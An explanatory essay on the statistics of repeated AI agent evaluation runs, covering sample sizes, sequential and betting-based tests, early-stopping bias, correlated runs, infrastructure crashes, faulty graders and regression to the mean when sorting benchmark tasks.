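For the three plans in the table, the formula gives 11, 46 and 54 runs, which is 8% to 15% too few, so a tester should check the final plan with the binomial formula. Halving the gap between the two values roughly quadruples the number of runs, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Telling 0.8 from 0.9 takes about 130 runs, and telling 0.85 from 0.9 takes about 470. Telling 0.9 from 0.99 takes fewer than half as many runs as telling 0.8 from 0.9, even though the gap is narrower, because outcomes vary less when p is close to 1.

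*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing whether a change has made an agent worse, gives an example of an agent that succeeds in exactly 90% of its runs, close to the threshold of 0.85. After 50 runs, and after 100, the 95% interval for p still includes 0.85, so the verdict is "inconclusive". The agent passes only after 200 runs.

A tester can also fix the required success rate and calculate how many runs each failure adds. GS and colleagues do this for control software that must succeed at least 95% of the time, allowing a 10% chance of error instead of 5%. The software needs 45 runs if it never fails, 77 if it fails once, 105 if it fails twice and 184 if it fails five times. They advise testers to add runs only while certification still looks feasible.

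That advice can increase the chance of wrongly certifying the software if the tester moves down the list after each failure. Suppose the true p is exactly 0.95. The software gets through 45 runs without a failure 9.9% of the time. Another 4.6% of the time, it fails once in the first 45 runs and never in the next 32, which meets the standard for 77 runs. Together, these give a 14.5% chance of wrongly certifying it, and further extensions raise that chance. To keep it at 10%, the tester must either choose one line of the list in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks.

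### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

A fixed plan can end early without changing its verdict. The 13-run plan can stop at the fourth failure or the tenth success, whichever comes first, so it takes about 8 runs on average if p = 0.5 and about 11 if p = 0.9.

In sequential testing, the tester decides after each run whether to continue. Abraham Wald developed the standard method, the sequential probability ratio test, for quality control in the 1940s. The tester tracks a likelihood ratio, the probability of the results so far under one value of p divided by their probability under the other.

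To test p = 0.9 against p = 0.5, the tester starts the likelihood ratio at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. To keep both errors at about 5%, the tester accepts p = 0.9 when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and accepts p = 0.5 when it falls to 1/19.

Six successes in a row bring the ratio to 34 and end the test. If the agent fails once early on, it needs eight successes instead of six. Two failures at the start bring the ratio down to 0.04, which also ends the test, but an agent with p = 0.9 starts this way in only 1% of tests.

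This test takes 8.6 runs on average if p = 0.9 and 6.5 if p = 0.5, compared with 13 for the fixed plan. Its error rates, 3% and 3.4%, are below the target because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. However, the test has no maximum length, and it takes more than 13 runs about 8% of the time. Testers usually need a limit, and a task that reaches it without crossing either boundary should count as undecided.

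Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* applies Wald's test to an agent that should succeed 90% of the time but may have dropped to 80%. The test is allowed to wrongly fail the good agent 5% of the time and wrongly pass the worse one 10% of the time. For a test whose length is fixed in advance, the paper gives 109 runs. This is reasonable, since the usual approximation for testing one agent against a fixed standard gives 102. The formula the paper cites would give 190, but it is meant for a different comparison.

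The published averages for the sequential version of the test, 52 runs if p = 0.9 and 34 if p = 0.8, do not follow from the paper's own formulas. Wald's approximation divides the expected final value of the log-likelihood ratio by its average change per run. This gives 1.994/0.0367 ≈ 54 runs for p = 0.9 and 2.376/0.0444 ≈ 54 runs for p = 0.8. The test therefore saves about half of the runs in both cases, not 69% when the agent has become worse (p = 0.8). The true averages are slightly higher because the approximation ignores how far the ratio passes the boundary on the last run.

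The savings depend on the true value of p. If p is about 0.855, between 0.8 and 0.9, the sequential test takes about 80 runs on average. An agent that never fails passes after 20 runs. This may help explain why Bhardwaj reports a 78% saving in experiments with five models, much more than the half that the formulas predict when p is 0.9 or 0.8.

Wald's test still requires a stopping rule set in advance. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a more flexible approach based on betting. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each run at odds that are fair if the agent is not good enough. If the agent is not good enough, the money is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The tester can check after every run and pause or stop for any reason, but may accept the agent only if the money has reached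 20 units.

The likelihood ratio for 0.9 against 0.5 is such a bet. If p = 0.5, each run multiplies the money by 1.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, so the average multiplier is 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that Wald's test is the special case that uses the best bet. In their experiments, the error stayed below 5% for every permitted bet size.

Results from sequential tests need careful reporting. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) points out that two testers who repeat the same evaluation may stop at different points. It also notes that testers must decide beforehand what margins matter, which often requires knowledge of the field.

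### More runs only for undecided tasks

Fifty runs of every task would be wasteful, since a few runs settle many labels. Suppose a tester wants to know which tasks an agent reliably solves at 0.8 and which it solves at least 10% of the time. A cheap scheme has two stages:

1. Run every task five times. If the agent succeeds once or twice, stop and label the task sometimes solved.
2. If it never succeeds, continue to 29 runs in total, stopping at the first success. If it succeeds three or more times, continue to 50 runs in total, stopping at the sixth failure.

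The first stage rarely discards a reliable task, because an agent with p = 0.95 succeeds at most twice in five runs only about 0.1% of the time. The second stage uses the 50-run plan from the table, so both of its error rates stay below 5% for each task.

The results from *AOI* show how many runs this would save. The agent solved 27 of the 86 tasks once or twice in five runs, and these tasks would need no more runs. The 29 it never solved would need at most 24 more runs each, and the 30 it solved at least three times would need at most 45 more each. Including the first 430 runs, the total would be at most 2,476, compared with 4,300 for running every task 50 times. The actual total would be lower because many tasks would need fewer runs than these maximums.

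A tester who only wants to know which tasks give mixed results can stop running a task once it has succeeded once and failed once. This saves fewer runs with a more consistent agent, because more of its tasks have to be run the full number of times. In the 20-run tests by Li and colleagues, early stopping could save at most 23% of the runs for GPT-6 Astra, which had mixed results on 129 of the 507 tasks, and at most 72% for Kimi-K3, which had mixed results on 408.

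*Measure First, Then Allocate* (2026) describes a way to choose tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by comparing its successes and failures on the same task. The method favours tasks that are likely to give mixed results in five runs. The chance of mixed results is 94% at p = 0.5 and 41% at p = 0.1 or 0.9. A tester who wants to label tasks should do nearly the opposite and give extra runs to tasks with p close to zero or to the reliability threshold. A task with p = 0.5 needs fewer runs because it soon gives both outcomes and is far from any sensible threshold.

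### Why early stopping biases the success rate

If a tester stops at the first success, c/n is too high on average. The record always ends with a success, so the estimate is 1/n, where n is the number of runs it took. A lucky first run gives an estimate of 1, and the unlucky tests that take many runs cannot bring the average back down to p. If there is no limit on the number of runs:

average of c/n = p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

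The average estimate is 0.26 for p = 0.1 and 0.69 for p = 0.5. Stopping at the first failure instead makes the estimate too low on average, at 0.74 for a task with p = 0.9.

The simplest remedy is to estimate p from the first stage alone, since every task gets five runs there regardless of the results. A tester who wants to use the later runs can continue until the second success, on run n, and report 1/(n − 1), which is an unbiased estimate of p. For example, if the second success comes on run 11, the estimate is 0.1.

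Bayesian methods avoid part of the problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) points out that a Bayesian update depends only on the prior and the observed results, not on the stopping rule, so the tester can update after every run. However, this does not make c/n unbiased.

Adaptive testing also distorts success rates pooled over several tasks. Suppose one task stops after two successes in five runs and another has no successes in 29. Pooling the runs gives 2 of 34, or 6%, while the average of the two success rates is 20%. Singh and Singh raise a related problem for pass@k: when the number of runs depends on the results, the counts no longer come from a single fixed-n experiment, so the analysis has to account for the stopping rule. Running hard tasks more often does not by itself make forecasts for very large k reliable.

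Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, developed a tool called optstop that stops testing when estimates become precise enough. In nine trials, each with about 200 test items and ten planned runs per item, optstop would have cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% while barely changing the overall scores. For estimates below 1%, it multiplies the uncertainty by five so that testing does not end before a rare success can appear.

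These savings apply mainly to averages. In one of the trials, a writing test, the tool stopped after 54 of 2,000 planned runs, having tried less than a third of the items. That may be enough for an average score, but not for judging individual items, most of which it never tried. The precision of the averages also calls for some caution, because in one simulation of pass-or-fail tests, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

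### What 3, 5, 8, 10 and 20 runs can separate

The table shows how much a tester can learn about one task from common numbers of runs. In each row, the tester allows just enough failures to accept an agent with p = 0.95 at least 95% of the time. The third column gives the highest p that this rule rejects at least 95% of the time. The last column shows how often an agent would fail every run of a task with p = 0.05.

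| Runs | Failures allowed | Highest p it can tell from 0.95 | Chance of missing p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 86% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.34 | 77% |
| 8 | 2 | 0.40 | 66% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.49 | 60% |
| 20 | 3 | 0.65 | 36% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.80 | 8% |

**Three runs** can distinguish a task that the agent almost always solves from one that it almost never solves, but little else. On *AeroCopilotBench*, two models each succeeded in about 59% of runs, but one solved 37 of the 73 tasks in all three runs and the other solved 31. This is some evidence that the first model is more consistent overall, but weak evidence that it consistently solves any particular one of the 37 tasks, because an agent that solves a task 80% of the time will succeed in all three runs only about half of the time. The totals are also uncertain. On *CoworkerBench*, the best agent solved 50% of tasks in all three runs, with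 a 95% interval of 40% to 60%, and the top seven configurations were too close to separate.

Five runs are usually enough to identify a task that the agent solves about half the time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and labels it "stable" if the results stay in the same band and "varied" if they do not. If the bands are success and failure, a task with p = 0.5 is labeled "varied" 94% of the time. A task with p = 0.9 is labeled "stable" 59% of the time, although the agent fails it in one run out of ten on average.

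*BC-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on business software, also uses five runs. It reports pass^5 but not pass@k, because engineers need an agent that works whenever they use it. Five successes on a particular task are still weak evidence that the agent will solve that task every time.

Eight runs of a task with p between about 0.32 and 0.68 will almost always include both successes and failures. *Bank-World* (2026) used eight runs on each of 25 banking tasks, and in one setting the model Grok had mixed results on 22 of them. Eight runs are less likely to show mixed results when p is close to 0 or 1.

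Uneven numbers of runs make such labels even harder to interpret. Across all the workstation experiments in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, small coding agents attempted 263 tasks between 6 and 31 times each and never solved 156 of them. A task with p = 0.1 would go unsolved 53% of the time in six runs but only 4% of the time in 31, so six failed runs are weaker evidence that a task is difficult than 31 failed runs.

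**Ten runs** have at least a 95% chance of producing a success when p is about 0.26 or more. They suit UK AISI's simulated cyberattack tests, where a single success matters, but they would miss an attack with p = 0.05 more often than not. They are barely enough to distinguish a task with p = 0.5 from one with p = 0.95 when measuring reliability.

Twenty runs per task are enough to distinguish a success rate of 0.65 from one of 0.95, but distinguishing 0.8 from 0.95 takes 50. Twenty are also enough to estimate well how an agent's tasks divide among rare, frequent and near-certain success. Showing that a task's success rate is at least 0.9 takes 29 runs, even if every run succeeds.

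### Comparing two agents

Comparing two agents on one task takes more runs than testing one agent against a fixed standard, because both success rates are uncertain. With the earlier example's error rates of 5% and 10%, Bhardwaj's formula for detecting a drop from 0.9 to 0.8 gives 215 runs of each version, or 430 in total. Testing the new version against a known rate of 0.9 would take about 102 runs.

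Twenty runs per task with each version of a model can therefore detect only large changes in success rate. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on the 507 Thinkingbox tasks. The observed success rate rose on 291 tasks, fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Only 164 of the 417 changes were significant, even with their lenient normal intervals. For a task with p near 0.5, the observed rate has to change by about 31 percentage points to pass their test.

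Differences in a benchmark average are much easier to detect because luck on one task tends to cancel out luck on another. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many times each agent must repeat the whole benchmark. If σ is the standard deviation of the score between repeats and δ is the gain to detect, their figures follow from:

repeats = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

At the median standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 repeats and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Detecting a 1-point gain takes only 8 repeats at the lowest observed standard deviation, 0.7 points, and 51 at the highest, 1.8 points. On the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, 9 repeats amount to 4,500 runs per agent.

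These figures allow a 20% chance of missing a real gain. Cutting that chance to 5% raises the number of repeats from 9 to 15 and from 36 to 59. Even with more repeats, the result covers only the average, so an agent could gain 2 points overall while becoming less reliable on the tasks a particular user needs. Nine runs of each task would usually be too few to detect that decline.

The best way to spend a fixed number of runs also differs. Milletarì and Kundu separate the uncertainty of a benchmark average into a part due to luck between runs and a part due to the choice of tasks. With M tasks drawn at random from a larger population and N runs of each:

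variance of the average = [variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) / N] / M

More runs per task reduce only the part of the average's error that is due to luck, while more tasks also reduce the part due to which tasks were chosen. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the tester has 400 runs to use. The average has a standard error of 0.025 with one run of each of 400 tasks, and 0.068 with 20 runs of each of 20 tasks. But one run per task is not enough to tell whether any task is reliably solved. Under the plan for telling 0.8 from 0.95, 400 runs would cover only eight tasks.

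## When do repeated runs tell less than their number suggests?

The calculations so far assume that runs are independent given p and that the grader is correct. If one server fault makes an agent fail all 20 runs of a task, the exact formula still gives an upper bound on p of 0.14, even though the agent might solve the task easily on a working server.

### How runs come to depend on each other

One run can affect the next by leaving something behind. A coding agent may find a half-finished fix from an earlier run, or a customer service agent may find that an earlier run already issued the refund it was asked to make. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make several runs fail together. If an agent keeps memories between sessions, its tenth run may also draw on the previous nine.

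Sometimes several runs are copies of a single run, as may happen when a service stores its answer to a request and returns it whenever the same request comes in. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026), which studies agents that remember their interactions, reports three runs at temperature 0 with identical responses. Counting them as three independent runs would triple the apparent evidence.

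Runs can also share conditions that change over time. Twenty runs started together may hit the same overloaded server, or a provider may change the product between two batches. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding agent Claude Code from high to medium on March 4. On April 16, it added an instruction to be less wordy, which combined with other changes to make the code worse, and it removed the instruction four days later. Each change affected different users at different times, and Anthropic writes that its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. A tester who ran a task ten times on April 15 and ten times on April 17 may have tested two different configurations of Claude Code.

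Thinkingbox resets the database and opens a separate tool session for each run to prevent direct links between runs. Li and colleagues require that two runs of a task never share database rows, stored tool results or the effects of earlier actions, because pass@k would otherwise be unreliable. This isolation covers only the test environment, so a change by the model's provider would still affect every later run.

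### The effective number of runs

Suppose an agent solves a task half of the time overall, but 66% of the time on good days and 34% on bad days. Two runs on the same day agree more often than two runs on different days, because they share that day's success rate. With m for the overall success rate, their correlation is:

ρ = (variance of p between days) / [m × (1 − m)] = 0.16² / 0.25 ≈ 0.1

If a tester makes all n runs on one day, the variance of c/n is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs. Statisticians call this factor the design effect, which *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) traces to work by Kish in 1965. Dividing n by it gives the number of independent runs that would estimate p equally well:

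effective number of runs = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For n = 20 and ρ = 0.1, the effective number is 20/2.9, or about 7, and the standard error of c/n is 0.19 instead of 0.11. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so runs on that one day, however many, can't give more information than ten independent ones.

The effective number describes the error of c/n, but it can badly understate the risk that all runs give the same misleading result. Suppose an agent has p = 0.5 on a task when the server is up, but there is a 5% chance that the server is down for the whole batch. The correlation is then just under 0.05, and 20 runs have an effective number of about 10.5. All 20 runs fail about 5% of the time because the server is down, whereas 10.5 independent runs would all fail only about 0.1% of the time.

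The ρ in these examples is different from the intraclass correlation between tasks, although the formulas look the same. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems five times each and found a median intraclass correlation of 0.74, most of which reflects differences in difficulty. This correlation matters for predicting results on new problems, because 495 runs of 99 problems give much less information than runs of 495 separate problems. But putting 0.74 into the formula for a single problem would wrongly reduce five runs to an effective 1.3, even if the runs were independent given p.

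A tester can't estimate ρ from a single batch of runs. Sixteen successes in 20 runs could come from independent runs with p = 0.8 or from a day when the success rate was unusually high, so the tester needs several batches to tell these apart.

### Evidence of overdispersion

Repeated runs show overdispersion when their success counts vary more than the binomial formula predicts. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 ICML workshop abstract, Buran and Čadek found signs of it on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools.

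They predicted each agent's success probability on each task from the agent's ability and the task's difficulty, then allowed the actual probability to vary around the prediction. A concentration parameter, κ, measures how closely it stays to the prediction. In the beta-binomial model they used, κ corresponds to a correlation between runs of:

ρ = 1 / (κ + 1)

A κ of 9 therefore means ρ = 0.1, and a very large κ means runs are nearly independent. Including κ made the model fit both benchmarks much better. The agents' ranking barely changed, but standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

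However, the fitted κ can be lower even when the runs are independent. This happens when an agent is unusually good at one task and so succeeds there more often than its general ability predicts.

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same kind of model to the results of ten small language models that searched for 95 known security flaws, with four passes under each of two conditions. Adding κ improved the score for predicting new data by 155 points, about seven times the standard error. When flaws could also differ in how sharply they separate strong language models from weak ones, adding κ improved the score by only 105 points. About a third of the apparent overdispersion therefore seems to come from a poor prediction of p. In the paper's formula, a smaller κ means more agreement between passes, although the paper describes it as less.

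Zhou and colleagues tested directly whether runs depended on one another. Among problems with mixed results, runs with neighbouring labels agreed 49.7% of the time and other pairs 51.9%, which is no evidence that one run influenced the next. But they sent the five requests for each problem in a single batch job, and the provider did not reveal the processing order. They acknowledge that their test could not have detected a gradual change in the service or a stored answer returned every time.

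### Faults that are not the agent's

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported how often the test system itself fails on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same harness under six settings. The strictest setting stopped a run as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the loosest had no limit.

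Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of runs under the strict limit, 2.1% when the limit was three times higher and 0.5% without a limit. The success rate did not change significantly between the first two settings, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost 4, because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. The success rate rose by 6 points from the strictest setting to the loosest.

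One task in the benchmark is to fit a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of data science packages, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others code the mathematics themselves and stay within the limit.

A crashed run should count as a failure if the agent used more memory than its configuration allows, since an approach that used less memory could have succeeded. If the machine broke down or the provider's service went offline, the run provides little evidence about the agent, and the tester can repeat it.

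Repeating crashed runs inflates the success rate if runs that are going badly crash more often. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 runs, fails in 44 and crashes in six. If all six would have failed, the correct success rate is 50%, but repeating them gives an expected rate of 50/94, or 53%.

The cause of a crash is often unclear, so it is safest to record crashes separately and calculate the bounds both with and without them. For 19 successes and one crash, the lower bound on p is 0.85 without the crash and 0.78 if it counts as a failure. The task therefore meets a reliability threshold of 0.8 only if the crash is left out, so the tester should decide how to treat crashes before the runs start.

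Li and colleagues count every technical error as a failure. This suits a customer who wants to know how often the whole service works, but it can understate what the agent can do. If 5.8% of runs crashed at random, an otherwise perfect agent would complete 20 runs without a crash only 30% of the time.

### Graders that reject correct work

A grader that wrongly rejects 5% of correct runs has much the same effect. An agent that always solves the task would score 20 out of 20 only 36% of the time (0.95^20 = 0.36), and it would pass the 59-run test for p above 0.95 only 5% of the time.

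More runs can't correct this, because they measure how often the grader accepts the agent's work. If the agent really solves the task with probability q, and the grader rejects a share a of correct runs and accepts a share b of incorrect ones, then:

p = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

With a = 0.05 and b = 0, p can't exceed 0.95. If a task is broken and its grader rejects every solution, the task looks unsolved no matter how many times the agent tries it. Each failure lowers the upper confidence bound on p, so the tester becomes more confident that the task is too hard for the agent.

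OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows how common such faults can be among difficult tasks. OpenAI selected 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, those that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82:

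- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One test required a function with the name get_annotation, which the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that repaired three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies to tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks had no faults, the overall share would be 16%.

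Faulty tests can also make a task look occasionally solvable. If the tests accept only one function name, the success probability p partly measures how often the agent happens to choose it. OpenAI's selection included tasks with mixed results, and 64 runs could not have shown whether the agent was inconsistent at solving the problem or at guessing what the tests required.

Fixing a grader can change results substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing scientific results. According to Anthropic, the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed these faults and used a less restrictive harness, but the two scores do not show how much of the gain came from fixing the grader.

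### Tasks that only look reliably solved

Loose tests cause the opposite error. If a test checks only half of what the task requires, an agent that always does that half will pass in every run, even if it never does the rest.

After the 2026 audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later examined the benchmark's 731 public tasks, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Human reviewers chose tests that let incomplete solutions pass as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while a parallel review by AI agents, under human supervision, put the figure at 4.1%. In relative terms, the two reviews therefore agreed less about loose tests than about the total share of broken tasks, which they put at 34.1% and 27.4%.

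A grader can also credit an agent with work it never did. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, traced such a fault on τ-bench. The benchmark runs the reference solution on the agent's database to determine what the database should contain after a successful run, and does not restore it afterwards. This fault doesn't affect the benchmark's own score, because it records the agent's result first. But Chen's separate scoring program read the database later, when it already contained the reference solution's results. That program recorded a success rate of 94.3% over 4,320 runs, while replaying the agents' actions on a clean database gave 65.5%. The correction ranged from 24 to 34 points, depending on the agent, and changed which agent ranked first.

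Memorised answers are harder to classify. Public benchmarks often end up in training data, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. A model that has memorised a solution may reproduce it in every run. Its p on that task really is high, but it may fail a similar task that was not in its training data.

### Checks a tester can make

Spreading runs over several days reduces the effect of conditions that change from day to day. If the days are independent and a tester makes k runs on each, n runs are equivalent to n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between runs on the same day. With ρ = 0.1, 20 runs are equivalent to about 7 independent runs if made on one day, 14 if spread evenly over four days and 18 if spread evenly over ten. Anthropic also recommends running tests at several times and on several days because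 it noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, though it has not measured the effect.

Running every task once before starting the second round, and recording the time of each run, also lets the tester compare early runs with late ones. Nine successes in the first ten runs and three in the last ten would suggest a change, because a gap at least that large appears only about 2% of the time if nothing has changed. Eight and five would be weak evidence of one, since a gap at least that large appears about 35% of the time. A change by the provider should affect many tasks, so comparing total successes in early and late rounds is more likely to detect it than checking each task alone. If the totals differ by more than chance would explain, the tester should analyse the early and late runs separately, because pooling them would average over two configurations.

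A tester can check the grader with work whose correct verdict is already known. The reference solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail any task that requires a change. Chen's tests of graders, which include such controls, detected 56 of 63 deliberately introduced faults, but none of the tests caught a grader that was too lenient about numbers.

Finding the remaining faults requires someone to read the transcripts, starting with tasks that the agent never or always solves, because a broken test or a memorised answer can give the same result in every run. If the agent never solves a task, the reader should look for correct work that the grader rejected, or for the same crash in every run. If it always solves the task, the reader should look for skipped steps and for knowledge that the agent could not have obtained from the task. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the tests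 required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not clearly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that the parameter was added to the Django framework "around 4.1 or 4.2".

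## What goes wrong when a whole benchmark is sorted at once?

A tester who sorts hundreds of tasks after a few runs of each will get many labels wrong. Suppose an agent has a success probability of p = 0.05 on each of 200 tasks, and the tester runs every task five times. The agent fails all five runs of a task with probability 0.95^5 = 0.77, so about 155 tasks look unsolved. If the tester then runs each of those tasks five more times, the agent will solve about 35 of them at least once.

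Many labels can be wrong even under a rule that rarely errs on any one task. Fourteen successes in 14 runs are enough to call a task reliably solved at 0.8, and an agent with p = 0.75 succeeds in all 14 only 1.8% of the time. But if a benchmark has 180 tasks with p = 0.75 and 20 with p = 0.95, about three of the weaker tasks will pass, along with about ten of the stronger ones, so roughly a quarter of the "reliable" labels will be wrong. The share of wrong labels depends on how many weaker tasks the benchmark contains, as well as on the rule.

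### Regression to the mean

A task can look unsolved because p is low or because the agent was unlucky. Bad luck does not carry over to fresh runs, so the agent tends to do better the next time on a group of tasks chosen for their failures. This is regression to the mean, and it also means the agent tends to do worse on tasks chosen for their successes. If p = 0.9 on all 200 tasks, about 118 will look perfectly reliable after five runs, and the agent will fail about 48 of those at least once in the next five.

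Suppose a developer adds a feature that has no effect and tests it only on the 155 tasks that the old agent failed. The new agent solves about 35 of them, so the feature seems to have made 35 more tasks solvable. The test can't show any losses, because the old agent never solved these tasks. The new agent would fail all five runs on about 35 of the 45 tasks left out, so a test on all 200 tasks would show about 35 gains and 35 losses.

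### Does planning make unachievable tasks achievable?

Zambrano and colleagues tested planning on 158 web tasks that they called hard because five models without a separate planner had failed all 25 attempts at each. In their framework, PlanAhead, a model writes a plan from the task's goal and a screenshot, and the same or another model carries it out. They tested 36 configurations, combining nine model pairings with four styles of plan, and three agents that made a new plan at every step. Each configuration and agent ran five times on every hard task, and together they solved 45 of the tasks at least once. The researchers conclude that planning "makes unachievable tasks achievable" and credit it with every success on a hard task.

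However, the planning agents had up to 195 attempts at each task, compared with 25 for the agents without planning. If an agent solves a task once in a hundred attempts on average, it has a 78% chance of failing 25 times in a row and an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 195. If about 52 of the 158 tasks were like this, the planning agents would solve about 45 of them on average, even if planning didn't help.

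The agents without planning were also still solving new tasks when their runs ended. As the number of runs per model rose from one to five, the hard group shrank from 188 tasks to 158, an average of seven or eight tasks per round of five attempts. Each round is expected to solve fewer new tasks than the last, so a sixth would probably have solved no more than that. The average planning configuration solved about nine hard tasks in its five runs, which is not much better.

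The repeated successes are better evidence that planning helped. The 36 configurations succeeded in about 2.9% of their runs on the hard tasks, while the amount the hard group shrank suggests that fresh runs without planning would succeed about 1% of the time at most. On the tasks it solved, the average configuration succeeded in about half of its runs. A task with p = 0.01 would almost never be solved more than once in five runs, so p was probably much higher on some tasks with planning.

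Even so, the cause may be temperature rather than the plans. The agents without planning ran at a temperature of 0.4, but the models carrying out the plans ran at 0, and a lower temperature can change p and make repeated runs more alike. A check on the 14 easy tasks avoids this problem because all the plan styles used the same temperatures. Qwen 2.5-VL solved all 14 with three styles of plan but only 12 with narrative plans, so the plan itself can affect results, at least for the worse.

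Zambrano and colleagues argue that their gains are not noise, because the confidence intervals for the share of hard tasks solved lie above zero. Those intervals show only that the planning agents can solve some of these tasks, which a single success would prove. They do not account for the possibility that the agents without planning might also solve some of them in fresh runs.

A fair comparison would give the same models fresh runs without plans, at temperature 0 and with the same limit of 30 actions. Five runs of each hard task would take 790 runs per model, enough for a comparison with any one planning configuration. A comparison with the total of 45 tasks would take 195 fresh runs of each task without planning, or 30,810 in all. The paper's appendix describes the hard tasks as "not necessarily tasks that are fundamentally unsolvable", which is hard to reconcile with calling them unachievable.

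### Fresh runs for both agents

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* interprets similar results more cautiously. Its unmodified coding agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Modified versions succeeded in 10 of 664 runs on those 83 tasks, solving seven of them at least once. The paper does not count the seven as gains, because the unmodified agent might have done as well with more runs.

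The study also shows how to test a change properly. In each of three attempts to improve the agent, it compared several variants with the unmodified agent on 48 tasks, with two runs per task. It then ran both the best variant and the unmodified agent on new tasks, using a pass rule fixed in advance.

| Attempt | Lead when chosen (points) | Gain on new tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prompt | +6.2 | −0.35 |
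| Changed way of editing files | +1.0 | −0.39 |
| Added sub-agent | +5.2 | +4.10 |

Two of the three leads disappeared. Choosing the best-scoring variant favours agents that got lucky, just as choosing failed tasks favours tasks that had unlucky runs. The study estimates that if five variants were all exactly as good as the original, the highest-scoring one would still lead it by 2.4 points on average. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a related problem with confidence intervals. When the top two candidates were nearly tied, standard intervals for the winner contained the true value up to 5.2 percentage points less often than they should.

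The third change also failed the pass rule, although the modified agent succeeded in 118 of 512 runs and the original in 97. That gap is 2.9 times the standard deviation expected from luck between runs, so the modified agent was probably better on those 128 tasks. But the tasks came from only 19 code repositories, and the gain was uneven across them. A test that treated each repository as one unit gave a 4% chance of such a gain without a real improvement, and the rule allowed at most 2.5%.

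A tester can apply the same principle to hard tasks by using one set of runs to choose them and another to measure both agents. In the example with 200 tasks, both agents would then solve about 35 of the 155, so the useless feature would show no gain. If each task already has eight runs by each agent, the tester can sort the tasks by the old agent's first four runs and compare the two agents on the last four. The tester can also avoid selecting tasks by running both agents equally often on every task.

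### Pulling estimates towards the rest of the benchmark

A tester who can't afford fresh runs can instead estimate how much of each task's record is luck. The agent's results on all the tasks provide a prior for each one, and updating that prior pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. With m for the average success rate and ICC for the intraclass correlation, the beta prior and the new estimate for a task with c successes in n runs are:

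a = m × (1 − ICC) / ICC

b = (1 − m) × (1 − ICC) / ICC

estimate of p = (c + a) / (n + a + b)

For the small coding agent, m is 0.195. Luck between runs accounts for 34% of the variance, so the intraclass correlation is 0.66, which gives a = 0.10 and b = 0.41. This prior predicts that over eight runs the agent would fail 84 of the 128 tasks every time, solve 10 every time and have mixed results on 34. The actual numbers were 83, 10 and 35.

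For a task with no successes in eight runs, the estimate is 0.10/8.51, or about 0.012, instead of zero. We would therefore expect the unmodified agent to succeed about eight times in 664 new runs of the 83 unsolved tasks, on about six tasks. The modified agents succeeded ten times on seven tasks, so the study was right not to count these as gains.

The prior pulls the estimates only weakly here because the tasks differ so much from one another. In the example where every task has p = 0.05, a prior that matched the tasks would pull every estimate to 0.05, whatever the success count.

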